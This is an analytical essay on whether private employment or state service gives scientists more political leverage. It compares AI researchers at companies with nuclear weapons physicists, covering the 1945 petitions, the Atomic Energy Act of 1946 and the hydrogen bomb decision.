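# Private employment versus state service as conditions of scientists' political leverage

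## How an employer shapes a scientist's political leverage

Scientists have sometimes tried to influence how governments use the technology they build. Physicists have tried with nuclear weapons since 1945, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried since the 2010s. During the Cold War, a physicist who designed nuclear weapons worked under a state monopoly and could, in effect, sell that skill only to the government at home. This was true even if a university or company ran the laboratory, because the state paid for the work and controlled access to it. Researchers who train large AI models at a private company can usually take the same skill to a rival, and they often own shares in the firm whose decisions they might want to oppose.

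It is unclear whether private employment or state service gives a scientist more political leverage. A privately employed AI researcher can leave more easily than a state scientist, but may not bother to argue for that reason. Researchers who own shares in their employer may also lose money if they win the argument.

Political leverage is the ability to change what an employer or a government does by damaging its interests or withholding something it needs. This is narrower than influence. A minister may listen to a physicist out of respect and still ignore the advice. The physicist has leverage only if ignoring the advice would damage the minister's interests.

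A scientist in state service works for the government or a body close to it, so a refusal to work affects the government directly. A scientist in a private company influences the government mainly through the employer. Suppose a defence ministry wants to buy an AI system and the company's researchers object. They can threaten to resign, and if the company fears losing them more than it wants the contract, it will turn the ministry down. This leverage fails if the ministry can buy an equally good system elsewhere or force the company to sell.

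In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) calls AI researchers and engineers geopolitical actors. Reis argues that states gain national power from strong technology companies and so have a motive to rely on them instead of restraining them. On this argument, regulation will be weak, so pressure from inside the companies matters more. This seems plausible, but a state that depends on a company also has a stronger motive to overrule the company's staff.

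### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how people respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it by complaint, petition or protest, which he called voice. Exit is the normal response in a market, where customers switch brands without explaining why. Voice takes more effort, but managers learn from it what is wrong.

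Hirschman also argued, less obviously, that easy exit can weaken voice. When a state school declines, for example, the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools, if they can afford it. The school loses the people who would have complained most effectively, and because their departure does it no financial harm, it has little reason to improve. Hirschman thought a tight monopoly might be preferable in such a case, since it would keep the critics inside. He saw something similar in politics, where Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile. In AI, the worry is that a company's most troubled researchers leave for a more careful rival, and nobody who remains is inclined to object. A weapons physicist with nowhere else to work might be more likely to object.

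Hirschman also held that managers take complaints more seriously when they believe the complainer might leave. A good alternative to the present job can therefore make a scientist less inclined to argue but more effective when he or she does. The theory does not establish which effect is larger. Hirschman returned to the question in 1993, after the collapse of East Germany. Mass emigration there in 1989 had led people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets, so exit and voice grew together.

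Loyalty is an attachment that makes members slower to leave. In Hirschman's account it mostly helps voice, since an unhappy but loyal member stays and pushes for change. Later writers on employment have been less sure. Managers have authority over staff that shops don't have over customers, and they may treat a complaint as disloyalty, in which case the loyal employee keeps quiet. It also matters whether a researcher is loyal to a firm, a profession or a country, and in a state weapons laboratory loyalty to the employer is hard to separate from loyalty to the country.

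### Bargaining power

Labour economics explains more exactly when a threat works. *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions*, Dau-Schmidt and Ellis's comparison of American and Japanese labour law, defines bargaining power as the ability to make an opponent accept an agreement on one's own terms. This power depends on how much a party can make the other side lose if they fail to agree, and how much it loses itself in the meantime. In a strike, the employer loses sales and the strikers lose wages. The side that loses less by holding out has the advantage. The law also affects these losses. For instance, if a government forbids employers to replace strikers permanently, striking becomes less dangerous.

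Dau-Schmidt and Ellis also give five economic factors that shift the balance. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied them to AI researchers when the researchers seemed to be winning. Google had said in 2018 that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after thousands of employees protested. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, had said in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power".

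| Factor | When it favours workers in general | Belfield's judgement of AI in 2020 | Belfield's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The employer cannot stockpile it | Favours researchers: services need constant upkeep, and consumer firms fear bad publicity | Little change |
| Technology of production | Work needs many people or great skill | Favours researchers: replacements are hard to find | Somewhat weaker if firms turn from research to implementation |
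| Economic conditions | Demand is high and replacements are few | Favours researchers: high salaries point to a shortage | Unclear: supply will grow, but demand may keep pace |
| Structure of bargaining | The union is large relative to the employer | Favours employers: few unions, many non-disclosure agreements | Little change, unless outside groups offer money or legal help |
| Commitment to collective action | Few members defect | Favours researchers: some have resigned in protest | Unclear: newcomers may not share the older culture |

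Some of these judgements rested on thin evidence. For commitment, Belfield relied partly on a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Estimates of the world's supply of AI specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, too widely to establish much about scarcity, so the case for a shortage rested mainly on pay. Belfield named the future supply of talent and the cohesion of the community as the two open questions. The table is best read as a careful account of what a sympathetic observer believed in 2020.

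The same factors both strengthen and weaken a weapons physicist's leverage. Weapons physicists are also hard to replace, but bombs can be stockpiled, so a government that already has an arsenal can wait out a refusal to design new ones. A shortage of physicists also gives each one less leverage when no other employer is bidding for them. In AI, scarcity makes a departure more damaging to the employer and easier for the employee, whereas under a state monopoly it only makes the departure more damaging to the employer.

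Belfield also drew on the political scientist George Tsebelis's work on veto players, actors who must agree before the status quo can change. In 2020 few prominent American AI organisations were developing lethal autonomous weapons, systems that select and kill targets by themselves. The government and the management of several organisations wanted wider collaboration on military AI. Belfield argued that employees were a third veto player, which the other two had apparently overlooked, and that a significant group of employees did not agree. A veto holds better when the players' positions are far apart and each group is united. Belfield expected both conditions broadly to last, but noted that the Pentagon's proposed ethics principles for AI might bring the sides closer.

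"Veto" may overstate employees' power, since they have one only if the work cannot go ahead without the people who object. A company that can find enough willing staff for a military project does not need the consent of the rest, and a government that meets resistance at one company can try the next. An industry-wide veto would require researchers at rival firms to refuse together. By 2025 that looked less likely. Reis cites reports, largely from outside academic journals, that large AI companies were doing more military work with less resistance from their workers.

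Even so, *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's early 2025 commentary for the Brookings think tank, went further than Belfield and suggested that power at AI companies may rest more with the people who build the systems than with chief executives. The main reason was again supply and demand. An accomplished AI technologist had told the writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number had since grown, but few could advance the field, and training more would take years. Losing staff could therefore destroy an AI laboratory but not an ordinary software firm.

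The commentary concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a model. Executives control the budgets, and training one model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. When people resign because they cannot change a company's direction, others replace them, often with similar ideas. The commentary suggests that staff organise to press for a seat on the board or for works councils, through which employees in some countries advise management. In effect, it admits that researchers' scarcity gives them leverage they have mostly not used.

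Because AI companies pay their researchers partly in stock, one premise of the Brookings commentary looks weaker than the rest. The premise is that staff have less incentive than leaders to maximise the value of company stock at all costs, and so may sacrifice more for their values. How much stock pay weakens this premise depends on the sums involved.

### An invented example

A researcher might hold $10 million of vested shares, which she would keep if she left, and $6 million of unvested shares, which she would lose. If a rival company offered her $5 million to make up for the unvested shares, leaving would cost her $1 million.

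Now suppose that she stays and joins a protest that makes the company give up a military contract. If the company's value then falls by 10%, her $16 million holding loses $1.6 million. Leaving would have cost her $1 million, so in money alone she does better to leave than to stay and win. Winning costs her less than leaving only if the company's value falls by less than 6.25%.

This example puts Hirschman's worry in financial terms, but small changes to it can reverse the result. If she has already sold her vested shares in a tender offer, an arranged sale in which employees of an unlisted company turn shares into cash, she has only $6 million left at stake. Victory then costs her $0.6 million, less than the $1 million she would still lose by leaving. The rival's offer also insures her against dismissal for speaking out. If the company dismisses her, she loses $1 million with the offer in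 hand and $6 million without it.

Scientists' ability to leave gives them leverage over the company when enough of them threaten to go at once and the managers believe them. Suppose the company is worth $100 billion and giving up the contract would cost its owners $10 billion. The owners will not pay that to keep one researcher, however gifted. They might pay it to keep several hundred, if losing them would cost more than $10 billion.

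A weapons physicist under a state monopoly owns no shares in the arsenal, so a successful protest would not reduce the physicist's wealth. Leaving may end the physicist's career, because no other employer can lawfully use the skill, but the physicist may lose much less if a university will offer a teaching job again. State employment alone does not determine how much a scientist would lose by leaving, so the scientist's other job options need to be checked in each case.

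### Comparing two technologies

Comparisons between nuclear scientists and AI researchers are common but seldom discuss who employed them. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, writes that the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, foresaw the dangers but "felt impotent", and that AI researchers are raising alarms just as they did. By contrast, Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*, an essay in a newsletter on AI research, describes scientists as having substantial political sway at the time and beginning to lose it with the later hearings of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Both accounts could be right, since officials may have listened to scientists without fearing the loss of anything the scientists controlled.

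The main difficulty in isolating the employer's effect is that nuclear weapons research and AI research differ in many other ways. Interconnects points out that the bomb was a clear target while the goal of AI research is open-ended, and that many of the bomb's builders believed they had to succeed or die, whereas investment drives much of AI. Relatively few people had access to nuclear physics, while AI research has spread quickly through public papers, although companies now withhold more of their results. Any of these differences could change a scientist's leverage regardless of the employer. For example, secrecy keeps a physicist from appealing to the public, and in wartime a resignation can look like desertion.

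The technology also helps determine who employs the scientists. Inspectors can detect radiation from fissile material, which helps a state police its monopoly on bombs, while the computing behind a powerful AI model looks much like other computing. Bombs also have no commercial customers, so no private market for bomb designers develops, whereas an AI model that writes software or answers questions has millions of possible buyers. Part of the apparent effect of private employment may therefore come from having something to sell.

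Nine cases between 1945 and 2026 help to separate the effect of the employer from that of the technology, because some of them don't follow the usual pairing of the two. The West German physicists who protested in 1957 and the General Electric engineers who resigned in 1976 were nuclear experts outside the weapons laboratories. If their leverage resembled that of AI researchers at American companies, the employer probably matters a good deal. If it resembled that of the weapons physicists, the technology probably matters more. AI researchers in China also work for private companies with rivals and shares, but under a government with far more power over those companies. If they turn out to have little leverage, private employment cannot be enough by itself to provide it.

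These cases do not isolate the effect of the employer. The General Electric engineers worked on civilian reactors, so they differed from state weapons scientists in what they built as well as in who employed them. Protests also leave better records than silence does, so the evidence largely omits scientists who weighed the consequences of speaking out and said nothing.

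## American atomic scientists and the law of 1946

Manhattan Project scientists tried and failed to influence how the United States would first use the atomic bomb. Within a year, many of them had helped defeat one atomic energy bill and pass another. Their expertise had not changed, but the war was over, they could speak in public, and many had left their wartime jobs.

### Wartime appeals

The main wartime protest came from the Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, at the University of Chicago. A committee of seven there, led by the physicist James Franck, completed a secret report for the government on 11 June 1945. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that the United States could not stay safe by keeping its discoveries secret or by buying up uranium. They expected other nations to make up the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight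 to ten. They believed that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust it required.

The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. If Japan then ignored an ultimatum, and the United Nations and the American public approved, the United States might still use it. The report also argued that if international control was hopeless, the arms race would begin the morning after the first explosion, so the country should wait until it had a larger stockpile. Army censors inked out one sentence and changed "million" to "thousand" in a comparison of the bomb's power with a rocket's.

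J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who advised the government on the bomb's use, rejected the proposal and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped to start the American project, then tried to reach President Harry Truman directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, he asked Truman to decide for himself after weighing the moral responsibilities. The petition was milder than Szilard's first draft, which opposed any use. Szilard and 69 others at the Met Lab, many of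 them junior chemists and research assistants, signed the final version on 17 July 1945. Only one other member of Franck's committee signed.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's subordinate Kenneth Nichols. Nichols passed it to Groves, who kept it until August. An assistant to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. At Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, military authorities stopped people signing because the petition implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it. Many other employees could not have signed because Groves's rules kept them from knowing what they were making.

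The petitioners had no leverage. They did not threaten to stop work, and by mid-July a strike would have achieved little, since the first bombs were almost ready. Groves, however, could punish them. He looked for evidence to prosecute Szilard, without success. Army files also contain two later lists that grade the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often give the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the Szilard petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, though the lists alone do not prove it.

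### Who paid the scientists

On paper, many of these scientists did not work for the government. The University of Chicago ran the Met Lab, the University of California ran Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state. The Army paid for all of it and decided what the staff could work on and whom they could tell. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, the University of California had taken its contract only as a patriotic gesture and had not promised to continue.

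DuPont's departure from Hanford shows how little the choice of contractor mattered. The company was determined to leave when its contract expired, so Groves brought in General Electric, which gained a government-owned laboratory near its home plant as part of the deal, according to the Department of Energy's *Postscript*. The reactors stayed where they were and the Army was still the only customer, so a scientist who moved from one contractor to another would have withheld nothing from the state. Scientists had leverage in 1945 because many of them could return to ordinary university posts, since the wartime project had borrowed so many of its staff from universities.

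### The threat to leave, and the departures

At the start of September 1945, Samuel Allison, who had helped direct the first bomb test, spoke for 17 scientists and openly threatened that they would not work on any study whose results they could not share freely. *Use of Atomic Force* (1945), a report in New Zealand's Evening Post, quoted him as saying that if strict censorship continued, "we will begin an elaborate study of the colours of butterflies". Allison also said that the bomb's use had horrified the group, but the threat concerned secrecy.

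By October 1945 the staff of Los Alamos had already fallen from a wartime peak of 3,000 to about 1,000. Universities were offering large salaries, life on an isolated mesa under Army administration was unpleasant, and nobody knew whether the laboratory would survive. Some staff had pangs of conscience and thought it should close or turn to peaceful research. Oppenheimer, its director, left as well. In February 1946 the water pipes froze for weeks, and more people left.

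Early that year Time magazine reported that the bomb's scientists had walked out on the Manhattan Project "almost to a man". Teller, who had just returned to Chicago, called the situation there "catastrophic". He said that only a handful of scientists remained and that they would leave too unless the Army made drastic changes. His account fits a staff of 1,000 if most were technicians and support workers, but he may also have exaggerated to put pressure on the Army.

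The departures damaged Los Alamos. According to the Department of Energy, the Army concluded that the laboratory had lost, at least for a time, the ability to keep implosion bombs ready for war. Implosion was the more complex plutonium design, which the United States had used on Nagasaki. As a stopgap, the Army concentrated on the simpler design used on Hiroshima, even though that design wasted scarce uranium. The scientists who left did withhold something the state needed, but most were looking for better jobs and did not demand a change of policy in return.

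Groves responded by improving the housing and utilities to make it easier for staff to stay. He also reduced his dependence on them by moving bomb assembly to a base near Albuquerque, under a special Army battalion, and hiring the Monsanto company to make components. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor, announced in May 1946 that from September the laboratory would stop paying for departing staff to travel home. Staff who had been undecided made up their minds, and staffing levels stabilized.

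The senior staff who remained used their scarcity to ask for better work. *The Postwar Laboratory* (Meade 2016) reprints a policy statement that six of them wrote in August 1946, after a conference of about 35 group and division leaders. They wanted the armed forces or companies to take over routine manufacture, testing and stockpiling, and Los Alamos to keep a research programme broad enough to attract the best people. They wrote that laboratory policy should follow national policy, and did not ask for a say in how many bombs the country built or when it used them.

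### The May-Johnson bill

At the War Department's request, the scientists' new associations said little in public for two months after Hiroshima. The Manhattan District, the Army body that ran the bomb project, told Szilard that the end of the fighting had not changed the limits on what he could release. On 3 October 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a War Department bill for the domestic control of atomic energy.

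Under the bill a part-time commission would set policy, and a full-time administrator and deputy, who could be military officers, would run the work. The commission would control ores, plants and patents and have full power over fission research on any scale. It could declare any information secret. A breach of security could bring ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, or thirty years and $300,000 if the offender meant to harm the United States.

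Drueding's (2004) history thesis on the scientists' movement, *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, finds no overt military power grab in the bill, which neither required nor banned officers in the top posts. Scientists in Chicago assumed it would lead to military control. They also objected that the bill left no room for a later international agreement and barely mentioned peaceful uses.

May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October, and called only supporters of the bill. Two days later Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed the bill in a telegram meant for publication. Herbert Anderson, a physicist who had worked at the Met Lab, wrote to a colleague that their leaders must have been "duped". Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, where wartime security had kept them from discussing their work with one another, led the opposition. At Los Alamos Oppenheimer had let scientists talk freely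 inside the fence, and they were more willing to believe him when he said that he was improving the bill and that public protest would do harm. In Hirschman's terms, loyalty to their director kept them quiet.

The protests led to a second day of hearings on 18 October. Szilard and Anderson testified that the bill would keep young scientists out of the field, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. This was a more measured version of Allison's warning. By 31 October scientists from every major project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. Most of its delegates were under 35. *Time* reported that the federation's lobbyists were working from an attic on K Street and were almost out of money, and that nine in ten had never voted.

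The scientists quickly found allies for civilian control, including the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a labour federation, and Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas of California. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan held up the bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The House Military Affairs Committee softened the bill in late October. Truman's administration began to withdraw its support in early November, and by December Senate opposition was so strong that the bill never came up for debate.

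### The McMahon Act

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy, opened hearings on 27 November with scientists as the main witnesses. They gave the senators lessons in physics, and the physicist Edward Condon advised the committee. On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill, which resolved nearly all the scientists' objections. Truman endorsed a civilian commission in a letter of 31 January 1946.

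On 16 February news broke that Canada had arrested 22 people over a Soviet spy ring, and letters to Congress in favour of the bill almost stopped. Groves complained of "loose talk among irresponsible scientists". On 12 March Vandenberg, who had earlier stalled the War Department's bill, proposed a military committee with the right to examine every matter before the commission. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington and won over General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, who favoured limiting the military's role. With Eisenhower's support, Hogness and Vandenberg agreed on a committee limited to military applications, and McMahon's committee accepted it on 2 April.

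The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June. The House passed it on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, with 71 amendments. Negotiators from the two houses then removed military participation in the commission but kept the death penalty for intentional leaks. Both houses approved the result by voice vote on 26 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

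| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Act of August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Part-time commission with a full-time administrator | Full-time civilian commission | Full-time civilian commission |
| Military role | Officers could hold the top posts | No formal liaison | Liaison committee on military applications |
| Information | Commission could make anything secret | Open unless the commission restricted it | Weapons information secret unless the commission released it |
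| Heaviest penalty | 30 years and $300,000 | No more than under the existing Espionage Act | Death |
| Fissionable material | In the commission's custody, with no requirement of state ownership | Commission the only producer and distributor | Under the commission's control |

The scientists won civilian control and kept the possibility of a later international agreement, but they lost on secrecy. In April, McMahon's own Senate committee had renamed the section called "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information" and reversed its presumption of openness. Under the law, weapons information was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government. The National WWII Museum's judgment that the law relaxed restrictions on sharing nuclear knowledge is hard to reconcile with the law's text.

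The bill that the scientists supported included the state monopoly. Drueding explains that making the commission the only source of fissionable material would prevent private monopolies from slowing research. That fear was reasonable, but the rule also kept private employers from competing to hire bomb designers and, until Congress loosened the law in 1954, reactor designers.

Civilian control also brought less independence than the campaigners had hoped. Louis Ridenour, a university dean who had worked for the McMahon bill, complained in a 1948 letter to the commission's chairman that the commission was reluctant to displease "ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces". *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's history of the commission, quotes the letter.

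### What moved Congress

Congress seems to have responded more to public opinion than to staffing at Los Alamos. If fear of losing scientists had driven its decisions, it should have conceded more as the laboratory emptied. In October 1945 the laboratory was near its lowest staffing, and opponents of the May-Johnson bill were gaining ground. By the following April more people had left and Teller's warning was in print, but spy arrests had changed the public mood, and Congress was adding the secrecy rules that Allison had said would drive scientists away.

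This is only one comparison, and many members of Congress probably did not know that the Army could not keep its best bombs ready. The people causing this loss had little leverage over legislators who did not know about it. Groves did know, which may be why the departures led to better housing but not to a more open law.

Prestige helped the scientists get a hearing, since legislators had no precedents for atomic energy and the parties had no settled positions on it. But it cannot explain why they won, because Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence were more famous than most of the campaigners and had endorsed the May-Johnson bill, which failed. Two hundred people at scientific and scholarly institutions around Los Angeles also signed a letter supporting that bill. The campaigners were better organised, and their cause fitted an old American distrust of military rule. McMahon presented the choice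 as one between civilians and soldiers, although civilians could also have run the commission proposed in the May-Johnson bill. His framing gave women's clubs and trade unions a reason to join a dispute about physics research.

The same scientists did badly whenever their aims conflicted with fear of the Soviet Union. They cared most about international control of atomic energy, and negotiations on it at the United Nations were deadlocked by the spring of 1948.

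Leaving still mattered indirectly, because a physicist back at a university could lobby Congress without risking a job under Groves. Time noted that Lawrence was keeping "his mouth shut" and suggested that his Berkeley laboratory was still too closely connected with the Army. In 1946, exit left some critics freer to speak, whereas Hirschman feared that it would remove an organisation's best critics.

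### Prestige without decision power

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis take a bleaker view of the scientists' influence in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, reviewed by Langosco (2022) in *Linkpost*. They argue that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to leaders are not enough, and that anyone who wants to affect decisions reliably must be the one who makes them. Their evidence includes the failures of Szilard and of Niels Bohr, one of the most famous physicists alive at the time. Bohr met Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, hoping to avoid an arms race. He believed that Roosevelt agreed with him, but that September the two leaders decided to keep the project secret and to have Bohr watched.

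Langosco accepts the weaker claim that people who want influence must understand the institutions they are dealing with, but is not fully convinced of the stronger one. The events of 1945 and 1946 give some reason for that doubt. The campaigners had no votes in Congress, but they helped defeat a bill that the War Department had written and Truman had at first supported. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a journal that grew out of the movement, also notes that many scientists tried to influence nuclear weapons policy and some succeeded.

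Burja and Lerangis can reply that the campaigners' influence was unreliable because it depended on politicians such as Vandenberg, who blocked the military's bill in October and tried to give the military more power in March. The reply is fair, but few lobbies of any kind could meet that standard. Their argument also leaves out a form of influence between access to a leader and the power to decide. People who cannot make a decision may still be able to make it politically damaging for those who can. Bohr had no means of doing so, whereas the campaigners of 1945 could make the May-Johnson bill embarrassing for its supporters.

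An earlier episode fits their argument better. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how Szilard persuaded Fermi, before the Manhattan Project began, not to publish results showing that graphite would work in a reactor. In 1940 Szilard also persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to delay a paper on what became the plutonium route to a bomb. Holding back these results may have slowed Germany's work on a bomb. At that time the scientists could decide whether to publish, but by 1945 the Army controlled their results. Ord concludes that the atomic scientists had great foresight and some notable successes, but did not obviously do good on balance.

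### The return to government research

Many of the scientists who left later returned. Groves joked that after about six months of freedom their feet had begun to itch. "Almost every one of them has come back into government research", he said, because it was too exciting to resist. Robert Jungk quotes the remark in *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, his history of the atomic scientists, in a passage that the Los Alamos Study Group reproduces. Jungk replied that only a minority had been free to choose, because the rest would have had to change their profession to stay out of government research.

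Both explanations can be true, but Jungk's is more directly relevant to leverage. Allison's threat to study butterflies had been credible for a few months, while universities were hiring and the government had no settled policy. But a physicist who wanted to keep studying the nucleus needed reactors and accelerators, which had become too expensive for a university to buy alone.

Groves's "almost every one" is probably too sweeping for the most committed protesters. The Nuclear Museum reports that few signers of Szilard's petition continued in the weapons industry. Many could not get security clearance, and others remained opposed to the work. But Groves was talking about government research in general, which covered much more than weapons.

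After the war the armed forces also offered to keep financing the university science departments that had grown on military money, and asked for no immediate weapons work in return. In October 1946 Philip Morrison, a physicist from Los Alamos, said that the services had supported half the papers at a recent meeting of the American Physical Society. Some schools got 90% of their research money from the Navy. Morrison expected the terms to become stricter later, but thought a physicist who needed large machines would be "more than human to refuse". A scientist who left a weapons laboratory for a university might therefore still depend on the military for money.

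## The hydrogen bomb and the second weapons laboratory, 1949–1952

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and within weeks American officials were arguing about whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos, which the Atomic Energy Commission funded, was still the only American laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. The commission's scientific advisers opposed the hydrogen bomb and some physicists declined to work on it, but the government went ahead. Edward Teller, who had first suggested the weapon in 1942, had more influence. He left Los Alamos in 1951 after failing to get control of the project, and within a year the government had opened a second weapons laboratory.

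### The advisers' case

The McMahon Act had provided for a General Advisory Committee of nine part-time members to advise the commission on scientific and technical matters. Oppenheimer chaired it, and the other members included Enrico Fermi, the physicist I. I. Rabi and James Conant, the president of Harvard. The committee was influential and, according to Hewlett and Duncan, had reversed commission decisions before.

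The committee met at the end of October 1949 to consider the "Super", the hydrogen bomb as Teller then imagined it. An atomic bomb would heat a mixture of tritium and deuterium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until they fused. That reaction would ignite a larger mass of deuterium. Deuterium was cheap, so designers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. None of the eight members present would endorse such an effort. Some of their reasons were technical. The bomb would probably need a lot of tritium, and the only way to find out whether a design worked was to build and explode it. They also expected a hydrogen bomb dropped from an aircraft to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. It would damage hundreds of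 square miles, so nobody could use it against military targets alone.

Members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment. They wrote that the bomb "should never be produced" and might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals.

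Fermi and Rabi, the minority, used harsher moral language but proposed a weaker commitment. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it. They thought available instruments would probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge. They didn't specify what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused, but Hewlett and Duncan presume they would then have reluctantly favoured building the bomb.

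The same report recommended more work on battlefield atomic weapons and urgent studies of new plants to make fissionable material. Truman could therefore reject the committee's advice on the Super and still expect its help with the rest of the arsenal.

### Truman's decision

The five commissioners were split. On 9 November David Lilienthal, the chairman, reported to Truman that he, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing the Super at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and go ahead if that failed. The majority was not firm, and by late January neither Pike nor Smyth would tell Congress what he now thought.

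Senator McMahon, whose bill the scientists had campaigned for in 1946, now led the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and was the bomb's most energetic supporter in Washington. In a 5,000-word letter to Truman, he denied that there was any moral line between one big explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, though they saw no need for a crash programme.

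In January 1950 the Chiefs criticized the advisers' views in a paper. Lilienthal tried to get a copy to Oppenheimer so that the committee could answer it, but Truman regarded the paper as confidential advice to himself. The advisers couldn't appeal to the public either, as the campaigners of 1945 had, because the subject was secret. Truman had already told McMahon and the attorney general to stop leaks after Senator Edwin Johnson, co-author of the failed War Department bill of 1945, mentioned the Super on television.

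Truman made his decision on 31 January 1950, in a meeting of less than ten minutes. He told Lilienthal that the Russians' behaviour left him no choice, and that Johnson's remark had ruined the chance of a quiet examination. That afternoon some members of the advisory committee thought they should resign. Lilienthal urged them not to resign so quickly that people would take it as a protest.

A mass resignation would have embarrassed Truman, but it would not have deprived him of any bomb designers. Most of the advisers had good jobs elsewhere and could have left with little harm to themselves. They lacked leverage because they had almost nothing to withhold except more advice. They could still be punished for dissent, as Oppenheimer was when he lost his security clearance in 1954.

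Hewlett and Duncan think the opponents gave up their immunity as technical advisers by arguing on nontechnical grounds. McMahon did complain that Oppenheimer and his colleagues had strayed beyond their competence. But a purely technical case would probably have failed too, since the committee itself had put the chance of success at better than even.

It is also unclear how much work on the hydrogen bomb would have stopped if the advisers had won. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, recalled decades later in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Norris Bradbury's Interview* that his staff would have worked on the bomb whatever Truman decided. But Truman could still have refused money or tests, and Bradbury conceded that nobody would have trusted an untested design.

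### Refusing to work

Hans Bethe had led the theoretical division at wartime Los Alamos, and in October 1949 Teller tried to persuade him to return to work on the Super. If he had accepted, it would have been easier to recruit others. Bethe seemed inclined to agree, but turned Teller down a few days before the advisory committee met. He had concluded that after a war with such weapons the world would not be worth preserving, even for the victors.

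Others hesitated as well. In February 1950 Bradbury told military visitors that some physicists had moral reservations. Others stayed away because they mistakenly believed that the remaining problems were mostly engineering, and he had trouble correcting them without giving away secrets. Teller added that the reluctance of older leaders was putting off other recruits, although the laboratory had attracted some bright young scientists. On 3 March Teller took his complaint to the Joint Committee and suggested bringing in British scientists, a month after Klaus Fuchs, a member of the wartime British team, had been exposed as a Soviet spy.

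A week later Smyth read the Joint Committee a list of people who were joining, including John Wheeler of Princeton, Emil Konopinski of Indiana and Marshall Rosenbluth of Stanford. The refusals had made recruiting harder, but enough physicists were willing to join.

Bethe doubted that the programme had lost any time. In his *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952), he disputed the impression that work since January 1950 had gone more slowly than was technically feasible. Two years later, in his *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said that there had been no clear technical programme when Truman made his decision, and that new calculations had soon undermined the optimism of 1949. Bethe was defending friends against a charge of delay, so he had a motive to play down any lost time. But Bradbury had also warned in 1950 that the hydrogen bomb was less certain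 to work than the atomic bomb had seemed in 1940. If the project mainly lacked a workable idea, the refusals to join it mattered only if one of the scientists who stayed away would have found that idea sooner.

Replacements were also becoming easier to find. Bethe recalls in his 1954 article *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb* that many of the wartime scientists had gone back to universities to teach. There they trained the people who would later do weapons work. The largest graduate schools in physics grew from about 50 students each before the war to 100 afterwards, and to more than 200 in some places. The theoretical division at Los Alamos shrank from over 30 scientists to eight in 1946, then grew to more than 50 by 1954.

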